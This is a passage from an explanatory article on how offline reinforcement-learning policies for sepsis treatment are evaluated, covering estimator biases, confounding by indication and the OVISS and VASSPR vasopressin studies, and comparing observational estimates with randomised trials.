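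Raghu and colleagues also tested the estimators against a known answer. In one test, they set aside half of the patients who had never received a vasopressor and estimated the value of that group's treatment from everyone else's records. Weighted importance sampling had a mean squared error of 2.04 with nearest neighbours and 4.65 with the neural network. A doubly robust version had an error of 3.90 with either, because its outcome model dominated the result. That model's own error was 3.87 in this test and 0.18 when they split the patients at random.

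The outcome model was far less accurate when the policy being evaluated gave no vasopressors. Part of that error may come from differences between patients rather than from the model. Patients who never needed a vasopressor were probably healthier from the start, so the patients used to calculate the correct answer differed from those used to calculate the estimate.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that treatment probabilities estimated from the same data often gave more accurate results than doctors' true probabilities, because the estimates correct for chance variation in who got which treatment. Suppose severe patients have a true 10% chance of going untreated, but 230 of 2,000 happen to go untreated. Giving each untreated patient a weight of 10, based on the true probability, would make them represent 2,300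 patients. Weights based on the observed rate of 11.5% bring the total back to 2,000. The estimated probabilities therefore have to match how often doctors withheld the drug at each level of severity, which a researcher can check with a simple table.

Newer methods adjust the importance weights. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that calibrating the weights cut the average error in a policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on one set of standard benchmarks and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a pole-balancing task. None of these tasks is medical, and calibration can't make up for a lack of untreated severe patients in the records.

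### What recent evaluations have fixed

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoid several faults of earlier work. In their system, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments for the next four hours, and a separate value model picks one. The researchers pair each state with the treatment in the following window. They compare the policy with a random policy and an estimate of the clinicians' policy, using both a doubly robust estimator and fitted Q-evaluation.

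The policy also spreads its probability over several treatments. Gottesman and colleagues recommended this because a record can then count even if the doctor didn't choose the policy's most probable treatment. Drawing proposals from a language model that imitates doctors also limits how far the policy can depart from what doctors do. If the model proposes no vasopressor 4% of the time in some state, the chance that at least one of eight proposals omits the drug is 28%. The policy can't withhold the drug more often than that in that state, however highly the value model scores withholding it.

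On 500 test patients from MIMIC-III, the doubly robust estimate put the policy ahead of the clinicians by 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation gave a consistent result. The scale runs from −1 for death to +1 for survival, with a discount of 0.99 per window. The patients had about 9.6 windows each, and 15.2% died. If lengths of stay don't change, a gain of 0.214 means about 12 fewer deaths per 100 patients, which would reduce mortality to roughly 3.5%. A gain at the upper end of the interval would mean preventing more deaths than occurred. It is hard to believe that different doses of fluid and vasopressor could save three-quarters of the patients who died.

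The same fitted Q-models supply both the direct estimate and the starting point for the doubly robust one, so models that overestimate the policy's value would raise both. This weakens Pei and colleagues' argument that agreement between the two estimates is more informative than either alone. They reason that the doubly robust estimate is vulnerable to extreme weights and the direct estimate to extrapolation. The confidence interval also leaves out some uncertainty, because it takes the fitted models as given and every resample contains the same number of deaths.

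Their doubly robust estimator also caps each window's probability ratio at 20. This keeps a few patients from dominating the estimate, but it can hide the harm of withheld treatment. Suppose doctors leave only 2% of a certain kind of patient untreated, and the policy being evaluated would treat none of them. Each untreated patient should then count as 50 people but counts as only 20. A never-treat policy would have been a useful check on this, but it is not among the policies they compare.

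*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares a learned policy with the clinicians' policy on 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV, using weighted importance sampling and 10,000 resamples. The cohort is large and recent, but resampling can't bring back patients whom the weights have excluded, as the five-window example shows. The study also compares the policies in subgroups, which is more useful. These include patients for whom its model often found at least four plausible treatments, where overlap is likely to be best.

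*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four estimators: simulated stays from a learned model of patients, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling, and a weighted doubly robust estimator. Using several estimators makes it easier to see when a result depends on a single method, although the fourth adds little independent evidence because it combines the second and third.

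*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluates its sepsis policy in a simulator, with a discount factor of 0.7 to emphasise immediate and short-term effects. At that rate, a death 13 windows after a decision counts for about 1% of its full weight, so withholding a vasopressor on Monday would barely change the policy's estimated performance even if it led to a death on Wednesday.

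Using several estimators may not show clearly which policy is best. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compares three learning methods, and all three produced policies that sensibly gave more vasopressor at lower blood pressures. The estimates from weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both varied widely, and the confidence intervals for the three methods overlapped. Reporting this uncertainty is more useful than picking the method with the highest average.

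### The minimum a reader should ask for

Any claim that a policy would save lives should come with estimates for the clinicians' policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating, for comparison. The random policy is included because it can do surprisingly well. *Position* (2024), which calls for a reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The results changed with the evaluation method and the way researchers set up the problem, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones.

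The example below shows such a report for a single decision in the invented cohort. The policy under test treats everyone, and the random policy gives the drug to half of the patients.

| Policy | Mortality, severity in the state | Mortality, severity left out | Effective sample size, mild | Effective sample size, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 11.2% | 28.9% | 800 | 1,800 |
| Clinicians | 12.3% | 12.3% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
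| Random | 13.6% | 17.7% | 2,880 | 720 |
| Never treat | 16.0% | 6.5% | 7,200 | 200 |

The estimated ranking of the policies makes medical sense when the state includes severity. If severity is left out, never treating ranks best and treating everyone ranks worst, which readers can easily recognize as an error. Had the report compared only the clinicians with a learned policy that often withheld treatment, readers could have mistaken the same error for evidence that the learned policy was better. Even a sensible ranking doesn't prove that the adjustment is complete, because a milder form of the same confounding could make never treating look less harmful than it is without making it look beneficial.

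The report should also give at least two estimates for each policy, one from weighting and one from a separately fitted outcome model. A large gap between them suggests that the weights are unstable or the model is extrapolating. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that the estimates are right. For example, when severity is missing from the state, importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator all give 6.5% for never treating, because all three compare patients using the same incomplete record.

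Researchers should report effective sample sizes by severity for both the learned policy and the baselines, along with the average length of the stays that receive most of the weight. If only a handful of severely ill patients support the estimate, the researchers should say that they can't tell from the records how the policy would perform for such patients, and exclude them from any claim about lives saved.

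## Comparing the estimates with randomised trials

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to wait for a drug or not, so those who wait are on average as sick as those who don't. A trial can therefore check an estimate from records if both concern the same delay. No ethical trial would leave patients in shock without any vasopressor for eight hours, so the closest available check concerns vasopressin, a second drug that doctors often add when norepinephrine alone doesn't keep blood pressure up. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published a learned rule for starting vasopressin, an emulated trial and a large randomised trial.

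### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. All the patients were already on norepinephrine, which means few of the zero doses of vasopressin belong to people who needed no blood-pressure drug at all. The researchers divided up to 120 hours of each record into one-hour windows, and the only choice in each was whether to start vasopressin.

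Under the rule, 87% of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals would have received vasopressin, while clinicians gave it to 31%. Treatment would also have started at a lower median dose of norepinephrine (0.20 rather than 0.37 µg/kg/min) and slightly sooner after the onset of shock (four hours rather than five). If the rule is right, clinicians withheld a useful drug from roughly 6,500 of these patients.

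Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated that the rule would earn 31 more points of reward than the clinicians (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian patients kept back for testing, the estimated difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The points combine deaths with blood pressure and other measurements, so they can't be converted into lives saved.

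The second estimate is easier to interpret. For every hour, the researchers recorded whether clinicians did what the rule recommended, weighted the patients to adjust for severity, and modelled the risk of death. When care matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when it did not (0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio held over a whole stay, a mortality of 40% would fall to about 35%. However, of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it, only 338 started it in the recommended hour.

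### How well the result held up

Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46, and only 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, so a fairly weak hidden cause could explain the result. The data did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. A unit that drains abscesses quickly may also add a second drug sooner. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may partly reflect closer monitoring.

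The study also included two tests that should show no association if the adjustment works. One replaced the outcome with whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block, and the odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). The other replaced the rule with starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock, and the odds ratio for death was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Neither result is statistically significant, but both intervals include 1.23, an effect equal in size to the main result of 0.81 but in the opposite direction, so the tests could have missed a bias that large. The second test is also an odd choice, because if early vasopressin saves lives, starting it at two hours should save some.

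The association weakened or disappeared when the researchers changed the analysis.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care matched the rule |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Intensive-care and hospital features added, Pittsburgh patients | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour windows | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not statistically significant |

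A benefit that depends on one-hour windows and these particular reward weights is weak evidence for changing treatment, because nobody knew beforehand that they were the right choices. Changing the discount, the windows or the weights produces a different rule, though, and the original rule may be the best of them.

### A reward that favours vasopressin

The OVISS reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets staff lower the norepinephrine dose. This can also improve the SOFA score, because norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min scores an extra point and vasopressin scores none. Three of the five parts of the reward can therefore improve after a dose of vasopressin even if it does not prevent any deaths. SOFA can favour a policy for adding vasopressin here, whereas in other rewards it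 can penalise a policy for starting norepinephrine.

According to Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a critique that uses OVISS as its main example, a death subtracts 20 points and a fall in the norepinephrine dose adds one. They warn that small rewards repeated over many hours could outweigh a death. Twelve hours can be enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a death at hour 60 counts for about −11 points at the start of the record, and a fall in the dose in each of the first 12 hours adds slightly more than 11. They recommend repeating the analysis with a reward in which the smaller parts can never exceed the penalty for death.

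With one-hour windows, the lower discount factors put little weight on long-term results, although Murray and colleagues also say that all the factors tested, from 0.90 to 0.99, emphasise them heavily. A death 48 hours after a decision keeps 62% of its weight at 0.99, but only 9% at 0.95 and less than 1% at 0.90. The lower settings mostly reward short-term changes in blood pressure and doses, which may be why the link with survival weakened.

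None of this directly biases the odds ratio of 0.81, which is calculated from deaths, not reward. But the reward affects which rule the method learns, and could have led the method to recommend vasopressin for many patients whose only benefit would be a lower norepinephrine dose.

Another criticism concerns the simple rules that OVISS compared with its learned rule. These started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours. All three did worse than the clinicians. Murray and colleagues reply that these triggers are too late to make a good comparison, and suggest 0.25 µg/kg/min or six hours instead. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the learned rule is any better than simply starting vasopressin earlier.

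Other published comments were also cautious. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Her reading is more careful than the headline. Lesnick, reviewing the study for JournalFeed, found it interesting but not a reason to change practice.

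### An emulated trial of early vasopressin

White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, asked the narrower question of what would happen if every patient got vasopressin within six hours, and did not learn a rule for whom to treat. They used the records of 3,105 patients whose septic shock was diagnosed within six hours of admission to intensive care.

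White and colleagues used the g-formula, with fitted models, to predict 30-day mortality in intensive care with and without early vasopressin. Predicted mortality was 18.45% with it and 19.34% without it, a relative risk of 0.95 (0.93 to 0.98). The benefit appeared larger in patients on less than 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. They concluded that patients benefited from early vasopressin.

The difference is only 0.9 deaths per 100 patients, and its confidence interval is surprisingly narrow. A randomised trial with 3,105 patients and the same death rates would give an interval of about 0.82 to 1.10, more than five times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Much of the extra precision probably comes from the models' assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, the interval understates the uncertainty.

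### The VASSPR trial

Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe a trial of two rules for when to start vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Under the early strategy, hospitals recommended adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, while under the late strategy they recommended waiting until it reached 0.4 µg/kg/min.

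The trial randomised which strategy each hospital used first, and hospitals switched every month. It assigned patients to the strategy in force when they first received a vasopressor for septic shock, and they stayed in that group whatever happened later. Patients who died before reaching the threshold still counted, so the trial avoids immortal time bias. Electronic orders specified when nurses should start the drug, but doctors could start it at another dose or not use it.

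Peltan and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in October 2026. The trial included 3,959 patients. Within 28 days, 31.8% of patients in the early-strategy group and 33.0% in the late-strategy group had died (HealthDay, 2026), or 1.2 fewer deaths per 100 with the early strategy. If we assume the groups were equal in size and ignore the grouping of patients by hospital, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 fewer deaths per 100 to 2 more.

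The investigators had planned for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. On the same assumptions, 3,959 patients would be enough to detect a difference of about 3.9 points. The trial was therefore likely to detect a large benefit but could easily have missed a small one.

Europa Press quotes Peltan as concluding that it is safe to wait to see whether a patient gets worse before giving vasopressin. It also reports slightly more cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, with the early strategy. "Safe" is a little strong for the mortality result, because the interval extends to 4 fewer deaths per 100 with early treatment, a benefit that most doctors would want. The trial gives no good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that the two strategies are equally good.

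Earlier trials also leave open whether vasopressin lowers mortality. VASST compared adding vasopressin with adding more norepinephrine. Critical Care Reviews reports 28-day mortality of 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine, a relative risk of 0.90 (0.75 to 1.08). Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The relative risk in VASSPR works out at 0.96, very close to White and colleagues' 0.95. The comparisons differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the emulated trial seems to have estimated the size of the effect about right while greatly understating the uncertainty.

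### How far VASSPR contradicts OVISS

VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule, which uses SOFA, lactate and time since the onset of shock as well as the norepinephrine dose. However, the two studies compared similar starting doses.

| | OVISS, clinicians | OVISS, learned rule | VASSPR, late strategy | VASSPR, early strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% (recommended) | 42.7% | 68.0% |
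| Median dose of other vasopressors at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Mortality | 41% in hospital | Unknown | 33.0% at 28 days | 31.8% at 28 days |

The first two VASSPR rows cover the patients whose treatment was most likely to differ between the strategies, and the mortality row covers all patients. The OVISS doses are for norepinephrine alone.

Many patients in VASSPR received vasopressin under both strategies, and many others never became ill enough for the choice to matter. The planners expected about 70% of patients to reach 0.1 µg/kg/min. Suppose that 68.0% of that group received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the other, and that the drug lowers a patient's risk of death from 40% to 35%, as the OVISS odds ratio would suggest. If vasopressin helps only the extra 25 patients per 100 in that group who received it, the early strategy prevents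 about 0.9 deaths per 100 trial patients. If it helps everyone who received it under the early strategy, including those who would otherwise have received it later, the early strategy prevents about 2.4 deaths per 100.

The actual difference of 1.2 falls between those two figures, so the VASSPR result is compatible with both the OVISS estimate and no effect. The trial therefore did not refute the algorithm. Better reasons to doubt OVISS are its low E-value and the fact that the association weakened in its own checks.

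VASSPR is evidence against claims of a larger benefit. If adding vasopressin sooner could save five or ten patients in every hundred, the trial would probably have shown it.

### Why late vasopressin can look deadly in the records

SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses an observational study by Sacha and colleagues of how the norepinephrine dose at the start of vasopressin affects deaths in hospital. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the dose at which a patient starts vasopressin depends partly on how sick the patient becomes.

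Two hypothetical hospitals each treat 200 patients with norepinephrine. At each hospital, 100 patients never need more than 0.15 µg/kg/min, and 25 of them die. The dose climbs to 0.4 in the other 100, and 55 of them die. Vasopressin doesn't affect the number of deaths in either group. One hospital starts vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1, and the other starts it at 0.4.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
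|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin started at 0.1 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Vasopressin started at 0.4 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| No vasopressin | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The drug has no effect here, and 40% of patients die at each hospital. But a researcher who compares only the patients who got the drug finds 15 more deaths per 100 after a late start, and odds of death 1.8 times as high. This happens because the late starters are all severely ill, while the early starters include patients who would never have reached the higher norepinephrine dose. Adjusting for the norepinephrine dose at the start can't solve this, because that dose is what the researcher is comparing. VASSPR avoids the problem by comparing everyone treated under each strategy, including patients who never got vasopressin.

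The same difficulty affects a hospital's check on whether its doctors followed a rule for starting vasopressin. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. When doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% of patients died, compared with 52.6% when they didn't. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was associated with 2.27 times the odds of death (1.08 to 4.85).

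The reported percentages imply that in 38 of the 57 departures from the protocol, doctors withheld treatment: norepinephrine reached 0.25 and they didn't start vasopressin. In the other 19, they started it early. About 63 of the 98 patients treated according to the protocol never reached 0.25 and never got vasopressin. They counted as following the protocol because they didn't become ill enough to need the drug. The comparison is therefore between a group that includes many of the mildest cases and a group in which most patients reached the higher dose. De Nadal adjusted for SOFA and for a score of the drugs supporting the circulation, but warns that confounding by indication may remain.

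Confounding by indication often makes withheld treatment look harmless, but it can also make delay appear to increase deaths. With vasopressin, for example, a late start can be a sign of worsening shock. Researchers need to know how doctors use a particular drug before they can predict the direction of the error.

### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and other researchers have also found support for that approach in observational data. Two large trials have tested it in the first hours of septic shock.

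CLOVERS, an American trial published in 2023, randomly assigned 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis to a restrictive or a liberal fluid strategy for 24 hours. The restrictive group received about 2.1 litres less fluid and started vasopressors earlier and more often. By day 90, 14.0% of the restrictive group and 14.9% of the liberal group had died before going home. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.4 percentage points in favour of less fluid to 2.6 points against. The investigators stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

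In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) enrolled emergency patients whose blood pressure was low after at least a litre of fluid and whose lactate was above 2 mmol/L. Before randomisation, they excluded people with limits on their care so that those patients couldn't distort the comparison. One group received vasopressors at once and little further fluid, while the other received more fluid first, with vasopressors later if needed.

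| ARISE FLUIDS | Early vasopressors | Fluid first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 481 | 482 |
| Median fluid in the first 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
| Given a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time to the vasopressor | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The confidence interval for the difference in days alive and out of hospital ran from −2.7 to 2.7. But Peake and colleagues found that the early strategy caused less pulmonary oedema, an advantage that a reward based only on survival would not capture.

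These results make it hard to believe that a general shift towards less fluid and earlier vasopressors would save many lives. The AI Clinician's estimated advantage was 27.6 points on a scale from −100 to +100, or about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients if we ignore the discount. In CLOVERS, the most favourable end of the confidence interval was only 4.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. But neither trial tested the AI Clinician, which chooses different doses for different patients over a longer period. It could still be right about some patients, though its developers would need to show that the gain comes from choosing the right patients.

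ARISE FLUIDS also tested a much shorter delay than the eight hours the man with pneumonia waited. The median vasopressor start time differed by only an hour between the groups. In the fluid-first group, three-quarters of the patients who received a vasopressor had started it within 3.1 hours of randomisation. Every patient in VASSPR was already on a vasopressor, so neither result covers patients left untreated for as long as he was.

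### Testing a learned rule on patients

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, listed in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, uses decision support in the electronic record to randomise patients to early or standard vasopressin, and plans to enrol about 300. Its strategies depend on the norepinephrine dose rather than a learned policy, but a hospital could use a similar system to deliver a learned rule's recommendations in a trial.

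Comparing the learned rule with a fixed threshold would be most informative. If a trial compared the rule only with usual care, a benefit could come from starting vasopressin earlier in everyone, which needs no algorithm.

Such a trial should also avoid enrolling mostly patients for whom the rule and the fixed threshold recommend the same treatment. To detect the 1.2-point difference seen in VASSPR with 80% power, a trial that enrolled everyone with septic shock would need about 48,000 patients. Investigators could instead randomise only when the rule recommends vasopressin and the fixed threshold does not. If following the rule lowered mortality among those patients from 40% to 35%, about 2,900 of them would be enough.
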